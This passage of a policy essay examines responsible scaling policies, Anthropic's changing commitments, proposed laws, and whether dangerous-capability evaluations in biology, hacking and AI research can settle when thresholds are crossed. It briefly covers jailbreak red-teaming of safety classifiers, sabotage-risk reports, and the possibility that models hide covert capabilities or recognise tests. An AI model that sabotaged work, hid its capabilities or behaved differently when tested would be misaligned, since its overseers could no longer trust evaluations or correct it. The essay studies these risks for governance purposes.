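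The timing fits his account. In its May 2025 report on activating ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic explained that it had started early to have the protections ready before it might need them and to begin improving them. Work continued after the launch, and in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic researchers reported a system that used one-fortieth of the computing power of their baseline and refused 0.05 percent of requests in normal use. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no single attack produced answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's.

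All of this comes from Anthropic and its staff, but outsiders have tested the classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the American and British government institutes each examined several versions before release.

The best independent evidence is in UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. Finding a jailbreak that worked across many biological misuse requests took about 40 times as much expert effort on the later system. The institute linked the improvement to new layers of protection at several companies, including Anthropic's classifiers, but it found such jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

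UK AISI attributed the differences between systems mainly to how much effort and money companies had put into defences and which systems they chose to protect. This supports the claim that effort produces better safeguards, but it doesn't show that scaling policies caused the effort. Fear of scandal or regulation could also have caused it. Defences against biological misuse had improved more than others, as one would expect if companies used thresholds to decide what to work on. But the institute noted that dangerous subjects with few legitimate uses may also be easier to block.

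Anthropic also credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Anthropic's example may well have helped, but it wasn't the only influence. METR was already advising several parties, and a California state senator and the British technology secretary had both publicly discussed responsible scaling. A company's example can also encourage others to weaken their commitments. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute warned that even the industry's leaders in safety were retreating from earlier commitments.

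### Goals without a threat to pause

Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 gives some evidence on whether goals work without a promise to pause. The company's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets public, nonbinding goals, and Anthropic (2026) posts dated updates on them. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) gives the original wording and deadlines.

| Goal set in February 2026 | Deadline | Outcome |
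|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customer data for safety purposes | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; Anthropic then decided against a follow-up goal |
| Start ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April; Anthropic moved a later deadline for one from May to September |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution, its statement of how the model should behave | 1 October 2026 | Partly done; Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October |
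| Build an internal method of finding jailbreaks as good as its outside testers | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |

The result on the jailbreak goal is the most impressive because Anthropic had described that goal as a research problem with an uncertain outcome. Anthropic compared its automated system with the best human submissions on eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took a day or two, while the outside testers had taken weeks or months.

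These results support Karnofsky's claim that public goals can drive work without a threat to stop development. They are weaker evidence about if-then commitments, because each goal was due on a calendar date rather than triggered by a capability test. Anthropic also chose goals it thought it could reach and judged its own success, which Williams and Freund describe as the company "grading its own homework".

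### What the public was told

The prototype argument explains why companies build safeguards, but it doesn't show that the safeguards will be in place when a model is dangerous. Anthropic had told the public that they would be. Williams and Freund recall that the company used to describe its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

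A company can pursue its goals energetically and still break that promise. It may be unable to provide the necessary safeguard, as Anthropic was with protection from state-backed thieves. Or it may have good classifiers but leave them off a model because a test wrongly cleared the model. Starting the work early doesn't help with either problem.

Defenders of the prototypes can fairly reply that they never thought voluntary policies would be enough. In 2026 Karnofsky was frustrated that people had treated the first policy as a binding promise to pause, though he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Their reply defends publishing rough commitments but gives the public no reason to rely on them.

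Karnofsky had warned about this in his Carnegie Endowment paper, which described work on if-then commitments as "experimenting and prototyping." He expected many of the tests and safeguards might look ill-conceived within a year or two. He also wrote that nobody should assume the commitments would be ready to contain extremely dangerous capabilities if those arrived within a few years.

The same paper gave a hopeful timetable in which formal standards and outside audits would become more important from 2025 or 2026, and governments might be able to base regulation on proven practices as early as about 2026. By February 2026, governments had begun to require companies to publish safety frameworks, but in Karnofsky's judgement they hadn't come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or pauses. In its roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate the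 work of large, top-tier research teams, or dramatically accelerate it, as soon as early 2027.

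## The case against letting test results decide

Some critics who thought the tests were weak concluded that something other than test results should determine when a developer must act. They proposed limits on the probability of disaster, limits on computing power, a halt to development, or a rule that developers must argue convincingly that their models are safe. Anthropic itself moved towards safety arguments in 2026. Each proposal reduces the role of dangerous-capability tests, but most still need test results.

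### Limits on the probability of harm

Simeon Campos, the founder of the French nonprofit SaferAI, made the case for probability limits in an October 2023 post, *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. In established risk management, he argued, people first decide how likely and how severe a harm they will accept, then choose tests and safeguards. Anthropic had started with capabilities, so a reader of its policy couldn't tell what chance of catastrophe the company considered acceptable.

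A probability limit makes that judgement visible to the public. A legislator can have an opinion about a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of a pandemic, but probably not about a score of 60 percent on a virology test. A single limit can also cover several dangers, because their probabilities can be combined.

It also makes uncertainty count against the developer. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people a year try to make a biological weapon and that each has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of success. If a model raises that chance to 1 in 100,000, it adds about 0.0009 to the annual probability of an attack. If safeguards stop 90 percent of attempts to get the model's help, the added risk is 0.00009, just within a limit of 1 in 10,000.

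Now suppose the testers think there is a 10 percent chance that they have underestimated the model and that the true figure is 1 in 10,000. The expected added risk becomes

0.9 × 0.00009 + 0.1 × 0.00099 = 0.00018,

which is almost twice the limit. The most likely estimate hasn't changed, but the developer must now improve its safeguards or its tests. Under an ordinary if-then commitment, the same doubt might have no effect, because the best estimate would still put the model below the threshold.

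But the calculation needs an estimate of how much the model helps, and capability evaluations are the most direct evidence for it. SaferAI accepts this. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) proposes that a developer set a tolerable level of risk and translate it into "key risk indicators", such as a benchmark score, and "key control indicators", which measure safeguards. When a model reaches a risk indicator, the safeguards must reach the corresponding control indicator. This is an if-then commitment with a stated reason for its threshold. However, an error in the test still causes an error in the decision, and the developer must also guess how many people will attempt an attack.

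### Compute limits and pauses

Barnett and Thiergart's argument that tests can show a capability but not its absence implies that a low score is a poor reason to leave off safeguards, even though a high score is a good reason to add them. They concluded that nobody should rely on evaluations as the main way to ensure that AI systems are safe. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates an international halt to the development of the most advanced AI.

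Others wanted governments to limit the amount of computation that a company may use to train a model. This limit doesn't require elaborate evaluations, because a regulator can estimate the computation before training begins, and a model's bad answers on a test can't change that estimate. Nobody has to agree on what counts as a substantial increase in the risk of biological weapons. The limit also applies before a dangerous model exists, whereas evaluators have to wait until the model is at least partly trained.

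However, the amount of computation used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. In an example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), algorithms become three times as efficient in a year. At that rate, a fixed limit would after two years allow models equivalent to ones trained with nine times the permitted computation. Regulators could compensate by cutting the limit by two thirds every year, but they would need to know how fast algorithms were improving. Researchers estimate this from how much computation it takes to reach a given level of performance, so regulators would still depend on evaluations, although these would be ordinary benchmarks, which are easier to run than tests for weapons expertise.

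A compute limit would also miss a small model trained on dangerous biological data and any gains from better tools after training. It would restrict some large models that pose little danger.

A complete halt avoids these measurement problems. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He argues that slowing down is not enough and the car has to stop, because the driver doesn't know where the edge is. On this view, poor measurement is itself a reason to stop. A halt depends on tests only when someone proposes to end it, but a test that missed a dangerous capability at that point would be as dangerous as before.

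Most objections to a halt are about politics and competition. Karnofsky said in 2026 that he had seen roughly no appetite for restricting the size of training runs or slowing AI immediately. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls stopping infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Supporters of a halt can reply that the conditional pause has not done well either, although its promoters expected it to be more acceptable. Anthropic was the first company to adopt one and later withdrew it.

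### Making the developer argue for safety

Another proposal extends the principle behind Anthropic's 2024 rules that a developer must give good reasons to believe its model is safe. If the tests are too weak to support that conclusion, the developer would have to find other evidence, add safeguards or wait.

Anthropic went further in this direction shortly before it rewrote its policy. In early February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do all the work of an entry-level researcher. But it said ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had therefore promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model could do all of a researcher's work. Comparing a model with its predecessor is much easier than deciding whether it could replace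 a researcher.

A safety argument can also use evidence beyond capability, such as how the developer monitors a model or whether the model tends to deceive people. The developer needs this evidence once a model has a dangerous capability, because it can no longer argue that the model is too weak to do harm.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how much such an argument still depends on testing. Anthropic makes eight main claims about the risk that a misaligned model causes harm in a high-stakes setting. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, partly because of its alignment assessment. The limitations Anthropic lists include the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities, and recognise tests more often, than it believes.

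In the report, Anthropic also considers it "somewhat likely" that, even if those judgements were wrong, its safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm from pervasive misalignment it had not discovered. So a single wrong test result would not defeat the whole argument. But "somewhat likely" is not much reassurance about a catastrophe, so the tests still matter a great deal.

### What Anthropic changed in version 3

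Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed the promise about dangerous models that was still in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table uses the July wording of the thresholds.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all frontier developers |
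|---|---|---|
| A model significantly helps people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe |
| A model replaces the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and propose policies for early detection | Make the same argument for well-resourced groups, which will probably require much stronger security |
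| Models with access to sensitive systems could commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Describe capabilities, monitoring and risk in public reports | Make a strong argument that the models won't do this |
| AI automates or dramatically accelerates AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, keep records of critical development work, assess alignment and publish externally reviewed reports | Make strong arguments about state-backed attackers, company insiders and the models themselves |

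Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation for known weapons continuously. For automated research, it commits to a programme of work but says it can't guarantee that such advanced AI will be safe.

Anthropic now relies on "strong arguments" instead of its old plan to define fixed safety levels in advance. In version 3.0 of its policy and the current version 3.4, it says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It recognises that this flexibility has a drawback, since companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Ideally, it says, third parties would decide which developers have to make safety arguments and which arguments are adequate. For now, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision about the company's own arguments.

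Anthropic also promised a risk report every three to six months. In each one, it has to include evaluations of the models' capabilities and behaviour, describe the safeguards, assess the remaining risk and explain why the benefits justify it. If Anthropic justifies proceeding largely by arguing that other companies' models create much of the risk anyway, it needs approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board.

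Outside review is required only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has removed information that a reader would need to judge the report's conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they see a nearly complete version of the report before publishing their comments. The Trust can also ask for a review at other times.

Arguments have only partly replaced thresholds, because someone still has to decide when a model belongs in a row of the table. The automated-research threshold has been especially hard to define. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Readers asked whether this meant doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the rate of progress. If effective compute normally grows 9-fold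 each year, doubling the rate means 81-fold growth in one year, because each of the two years' progress multiplies it by 9.

In July Anthropic revised the threshold again. It decided not to count cases where AI tools greatly accelerate research but other obstacles slow it down just as much, because it wanted to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement.

### The collective action argument

Anthropic's main reason for dropping the implied pause would apply even if its tests were perfect. If one company stops while less careful competitors continue, those competitors determine how dangerous the industry becomes. The company that stopped also loses some of its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and to influence policy. A pause that reduces the risk from one company's models could therefore increase the total risk.

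Anthropic said that ambiguous test results had weakened its case to others, that the political climate was hostile to regulation, and that some future safeguards would be very hard for one company to provide alone. It cited a RAND report's finding that stopping the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Karnofsky argued that some competitors would treat a unilateral pause as an opportunity to catch up. He compared it to a race in which the leader can most credibly offer a draw. He expected that a company that stopped alone would look deluded in the political climate of early 2026. He thought a unilateral pause might be right in the future, but had little confidence that anyone could specify the conditions for one in advance.

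This is a serious argument against promising to pause regardless of what competitors do. It is less persuasive for a company with a large lead, and Anthropic allows for that. Anthropic promises to delay as necessary if it has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold. The delay would last until it can make a strong safety argument or loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic promises to match their overall reduction in risk, delaying if necessary.

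To apply these promises, Anthropic has to know what its competitors' models can do and how good their safeguards are. That is harder than testing its own models, because competitors may use their most important models only internally. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions apply.

### Reactions to the change

Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, were rather negative at first but became more positive on closer reading. They saw three choices for Anthropic. It could keep its promise and fall behind, keep the promise but use an exception to avoid pausing, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last, honest option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

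In 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a clearly malicious developer heading for imminent catastrophe. The next version widened it, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic used to start from strong requirements that it might relax, but now it starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. This change did not affect the safeguards already in place.

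Williams and Freund still thought that dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A company that stops development sends a strong signal of danger, and they did not expect a report admitting high risk while defending deployment to have the same effect. They worried that other companies would weaken their promises without matching Anthropic's transparency. They suggested that Anthropic could have promised minimum spending on its safety goals or required board approval for its most capable models. They added that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should also campaign harder for regulation.

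Other critics said the change broke a promise that people had relied on when choosing where to work. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might do so if competitors didn't adopt similar commitments. That is accurate, but it also means the promise was never firm.

### A threshold met by expectation

In November 2026, Anthropic decided, without waiting for a model to pass a test, that it had reached the automated-research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company said in a financial filing on 10 November that it had based the decision on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold.

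Anthropic's policy allows this because the threshold covers a doubling of progress that the company observes or expects. Benchmark trends come too late to warn of such a change, since they measure models that earlier research produced. In a review of Anthropic's August report, METR calculated from private figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

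Acting on a forecast solves the problem of late evidence, but the forecast still relies partly on measurements of earlier models. Forecasts are also harder for outsiders to check. Zinner notes that METR could not share some of Anthropic's forecasts because the company had redacted them, and that the filing did not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration they would bring.

The decision commits Anthropic to the security, monitoring and alignment work in its own plan, but not to a pause. It might not require outside review either, because the rule on outside review refers to a particular model that crosses the threshold.

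### Laws that rely on developers' tests

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so coverage doesn't depend on a capability test. But those developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they set thresholds and assess whether a model could cause a catastrophe. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their risk assessments for models in internal use.

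SB 53 leaves the thresholds and tests to the companies. A developer that follows a reasonable framework and misses a dangerous capability may not have broken any rule. The law does make promises harder to ignore while they are in force, but a company can revise its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change.

The EU Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act, goes further. Its signatories agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Under the Act, regulators presume that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has to evaluate the model and compare it with risk tiers based at least partly on capabilities. The decision to proceed therefore depends on evaluations much as it did in the original scaling policies, although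 training computation determines which models the developer must examine.

In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary arrangement under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. This gives the company's tests an independent check but leaves little time for elicitation, given that METR found ten days too short in 2024. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Officials with this power can act even if a model hasn't failed a published test, and when they do, companies and the public have no clear way to predict or check the decision.

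Amodei wanted the order to go further. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also proposes regular risk reports and independent evaluators.

A draft bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress that autumn would have given evaluators a large role. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. The government could block only models that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in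 damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

Anthropic's own policy recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety. The draft bill would instead have put the burden of proof on the government, which would have needed evidence of imminent danger. An inconclusive evaluation would usually have left the developer free to release the model.

### Amodei's November proposals

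Amodei set out a stronger plan on 30 November, with five principles for legislation. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) summarises them. Companies would assess risks whenever a frontier model begins training or internal use. Governments or licensed testers could block both releases and internal training. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to employees'. These three measures would give independent people more information and authority but would rely on evaluations at least as much as the current system does.

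Amodei also proposed a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. This rule depends much less on dangerous-capability tests, because a regulator would have to establish that the new model was more capable than the last one, but not that it was dangerous. The wait would give evaluators more time, and it would slow development even if they found nothing.

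Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Häggström considers this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that AI goes through six more generations after it begins to improve itself rapidly. Waits of 14 days would then add only 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add a year to a year and a half.

Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident caused the delay. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also stopped the general release of new advanced models. Parekh adds that this pause is to last until the classifiers that block misuse improve. Ending it therefore depends on a test of safeguards, not on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

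Nine months after Anthropic dropped its implied commitment to pause, it was delaying its own work even though no threshold required it to. This shows that a company can be cautious voluntarily. But Amodei presented the steps as experiments, so nobody can count on Anthropic to repeat them.

He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they had complied with AI regulation. Liability doesn't depend on a test finding a danger before release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but not sufficient on its own. After a large enough catastrophe, a company might be unable to pay for the damage, and a court could not undo it.

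According to 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), Amodei promised in December that Anthropic would support all five principles. He admitted that the October draft would have overridden too many state laws and said federal rules should mainly set a minimum.

His final principle is closest to the original if-then commitments. Developers could not train or deploy a model past a capability threshold unless its safety and security had improved enough to match. A law could apply this to every leading American developer, which would answer much of Anthropic's objection to pausing alone. But legislators or regulators would have to decide which evaluations show that a model has reached a threshold, and Anthropic's policy still leaves that question open.

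## Whether tests can show which side of a threshold a model is on

Amodei's last principle, like every threshold before it, works only if someone can tell when a model has crossed the threshold. People who want a science of evaluations expect that, with better methods, a developer whose model is close to a threshold will be able to get a clear test result before it has to decide. Supporters of margins think the developer can manage without a clear result, because it acts before the model reaches the threshold. They would expect unclear tests to add some expense but little risk. Barnett and Thiergart's argument suggests, more pessimistically, that tests will stay unclear just when a model is close enough to a threshold for the answer to matter.

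Everyone agrees that simple tests were good enough for weak models, so only evidence about models near a threshold can settle the dispute over testing. By late 2026, such evidence existed in biology, hacking and AI research.

### How easy tests stop being informative

Biology has the longest record of such tests. A model that fails a set of textbook questions is probably low-risk, but Karnofsky pointed out in 2024 that a pass is neither reassuring nor a clear sign of danger.

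Passing a test is stronger evidence that a model is dangerous when fewer harmless models also pass. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous and that every dangerous model passes the test. If 10 percent of harmless models also pass, a pass raises the chance of danger to 53 percent. If 90 percent of harmless models pass, it raises the chance only to 11 percent. The same questions therefore stop separating dangerous models from harmless ones once nearly every model can answer them.

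Anthropic said it was in this position in February 2026. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were too weak to show that the risk was high. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity", and Karnofsky calls it the grey zone. The company concluded more generally that the science of evaluation was not developed enough to provide "dispositive answers" about whether models had passed its thresholds.

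The risk report that Anthropic published the same month contains the scores behind this judgement. It compares the strongest models, which had ASL-3 safeguards, with weaker ones that Anthropic kept at ASL-2.

| Test | Stronger models | Weaker models | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial of planning to acquire a biological weapon | 63% ± 13 (Claude Opus 4), 2.53 times the control group | 42% ± 11 (Claude Sonnet 4), 1.70 times | ASL-3 line: 2.8 times |
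| Long virology task | 0.912 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.635 (Claude Sonnet 4) | ASL-3 line: 0.8 |
| Virology questions with images | 48.3% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 39.7% (Claude Sonnet 3.7) | Human experts: 22.1% |
| Four sets of laboratory questions | Above the human level on all four | Close to it on three, far below on one | Human level |

On the questions with images, even the weaker model scored well above human experts. Anthropic now reports that score only to follow the trend.

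The planning trial came closest to measuring what an attacker would gain. Participants had two days to draft a plan, using either the internet alone or a version of Claude without safeguards, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group scored 25 percent, so the group with Claude needed about 70 percent to reach the threshold. Claude Opus 4's score of 63 percent, give or take 13 points, could put it on either side, even before allowing for uncertainty in the control group's score. Claude Sonnet 4's score was clearly below the threshold. The trial could therefore place only the weaker model, as one would expect from Barnett and Thiergart's argument.

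Anthropic gave three reasons why such scores are hard to translate into real danger. It doesn't know who the attackers would be or how skilled they are, experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge (practical skill learned by doing), and the tests use harmless proxy tasks. Only the last is a weakness in the tests. Even a perfect measurement of the model would leave the other two questions open, so removing the grey zone in biology also requires research on attackers and laboratory work.

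### Acting without an answer

In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 without showing that the model had crossed the threshold. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes the company's description of this as a "precautionary and provisional action". Anthropic later explained that it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop biological weapons.

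This supports the case for margins, since Anthropic applied the safeguards without ever establishing which side of the threshold the model was on. But the decision also reduced the evidence available. Anthropic now gives ASL-3 safeguards to every model at least about as capable as Claude Opus 4, and it saves its expensive human trials for weaker models that might qualify for lighter protection. That is a sensible way to spend a testing budget, but it means that Anthropic did not repeat the planning trial on Claude Opus 4.6, the model whose side of the threshold was most in doubt.

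### The laboratory trial

Anthropic looked for better evidence by supporting what it called an extensive wet-lab trial, in which people work with real cells and chemicals. Anthropic didn't name the trial, but it was probably the one in Hong, Kleinman and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, helped fund that study, and the researchers thank Anthropic staff for help with its design and operations.

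Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that block dangerous answers. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups worked on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its known genetic sequence. They used safe substitute materials and had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to choose, and the judges didn't know which group each sample came from.

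On the study's main measure, completing the three central tasks, four people with AI models succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five people without them (6.6 percent). The models seemed to help more with partial progress. The group that had them did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant, and got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent range runs from 0.74, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62.

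The trial turned out to be too small. The researchers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the other group to finish the central tasks. So few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Suppose someone had thought the models were equally likely to double the odds or have no effect. After learning only that the trial had found no significant difference, this person should still have put the chance of a doubling at about 40 percent.

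More participants would solve that problem. By a standard approximation, a trial needs about 350 people in each group to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent. Supporters of a science of evaluations have this kind of improvement in mind, and it depends mostly on funding.

Elicitation is a harder problem, because the participants in this trial did it themselves. They had four hours of training in using AI models, and 40 percent of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. A more practised attacker might get more out of the same models, although participants who used them more heavily were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, the one central task with enough successes to check. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Their trial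 also left out obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory, steps that would make a real attempt harder.

Newer models had also replaced the ones tested by the time the paper appeared. The trial began on 26 June 2025 with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and participants got Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before it ended. When the paper appeared on 18 February 2026, even Opus 4.1 was about six months old, and Anthropic's best model was Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave this delay as a main reason why the evidence remained ambiguous.

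Evidence of danger holds up better with age than a finding of no effect. If models from mid-2025 had clearly turned novices into competent virologists, a second trial wouldn't be needed to conclude that stronger models could probably do the same. But a finding of no effect starts to lose its value when a stronger model comes out. Slow trials can therefore show that current models are dangerous but not that they are safe.

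### Hacking

Hacking is easier to test because a tester can attack a copy of real software on an isolated computer without hurting anyone. Better tests should therefore be most likely to give clear answers about hacking.

The best-studied case is Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 Anthropic considered the model's hacking skills so dangerous that it gave access only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software through Project Glasswing. Two months later, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, collected the public evidence. It separated two skills that an attacker needs: finding a flaw in software, and exploiting that flaw to make the software do something its owner doesn't want.

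Mythos Preview was clearly ahead at exploiting flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent range of three to 13 months. Newer and harder benchmarks, such as ExploitBench, showed that it was also better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Sceptics had argued that the two were about equally good, but some had relied on results for an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and others had used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. This supports the view that better tests can resolve a dispute, which in this case took about two months.

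Epoch AI couldn't say how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws because every public benchmark for that skill had become too easy, so it looked at real discoveries instead. Serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations were 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But people were also searching much harder, because Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data whose maintainers had reportedly already used several other AI scanners.

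To separate Mythos Preview's skill from the extra spending, someone would have to give an older model the same budget and code. Without that comparison, Epoch AI thought the newer model's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false reports and was better at judging which flaws were serious. That could still matter in practice, since people have to check each report.

Even the clear finding, that the model is seven months ahead of a trend, doesn't show which side of a threshold it is on. The finding describes speed and doesn't establish how much hacking ability is too much. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, but its scaling policy has no threshold for hacking, so no if-then commitment required the restriction.

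The pace of improvement has also been hard to estimate. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that pace. It was unclear whether they marked a new trend or a single jump.

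This is a problem for supporters of margins. A developer whose alarm was set three doublings below a threshold would have expected two years' warning on the November estimate and 14 months on the February one. An early alarm reduces the need to measure a model precisely, but the developer still needs to know roughly how fast models are approaching the threshold.

### AI research

Developers have an advantage in testing whether AI can automate AI research, because they can watch models do the real work in-house and don't need a harmless substitute for it. Even so, Anthropic found this threshold harder to judge as its models improved.

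In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low because it believed Claude Opus 4.6 was far from being able to automate the work. Its tests offered limited support for that belief. The model scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal set of research tasks. The designer of another set had judged that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher, and the model scored 0.613. As with the biology questions, the score no longer ruled out the ability but didn't establish it either.

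That gave more weight to Anthropic's survey of 16 technical staff. None of them thought that, with three months of improvements to the surrounding software, the model would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher. Even if the 16 had been a random sample, this result would be compatible with about 17 percent of all staff thinking it would. The respondents' estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ranged from 30 to 700 percent.

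METR (2026) reviewed this part of the report in May, with access to some unpublished material, and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its rating. It found significant problems in the overall argument and in how Anthropic had interpreted the staff survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* keeps that conclusion. METR objected to the quality of the evidence, so the rating could still be correct. But if experts with privileged access don't find the case for low risk convincing, the test results behind it have not settled whether the risk is low.

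In July Anthropic defined the threshold in more detail. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost or, as before, if the pace of progress doubles.

For the first condition, Anthropic had a harder test by August. Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* describes it as a set of problems that came up inside the company and that someone eventually solved. The model has to find the underlying cause of each one. Anthropic removed the problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve, which left room for stronger models to improve. Its best internal model scored 62.8 percent, and the company thinks a model that scored 85 percent could replace its research staff.

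This answer, from a harder test, is clearer than the one in February. But the 85 percent line is Anthropic's own judgement, and finding the cause of a problem is only part of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how employees move from tasks that others specify to broader goals, and eventually to deciding which problems are worth working on. Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code by May 2026, but that is weak evidence of how well it can do the most senior work.

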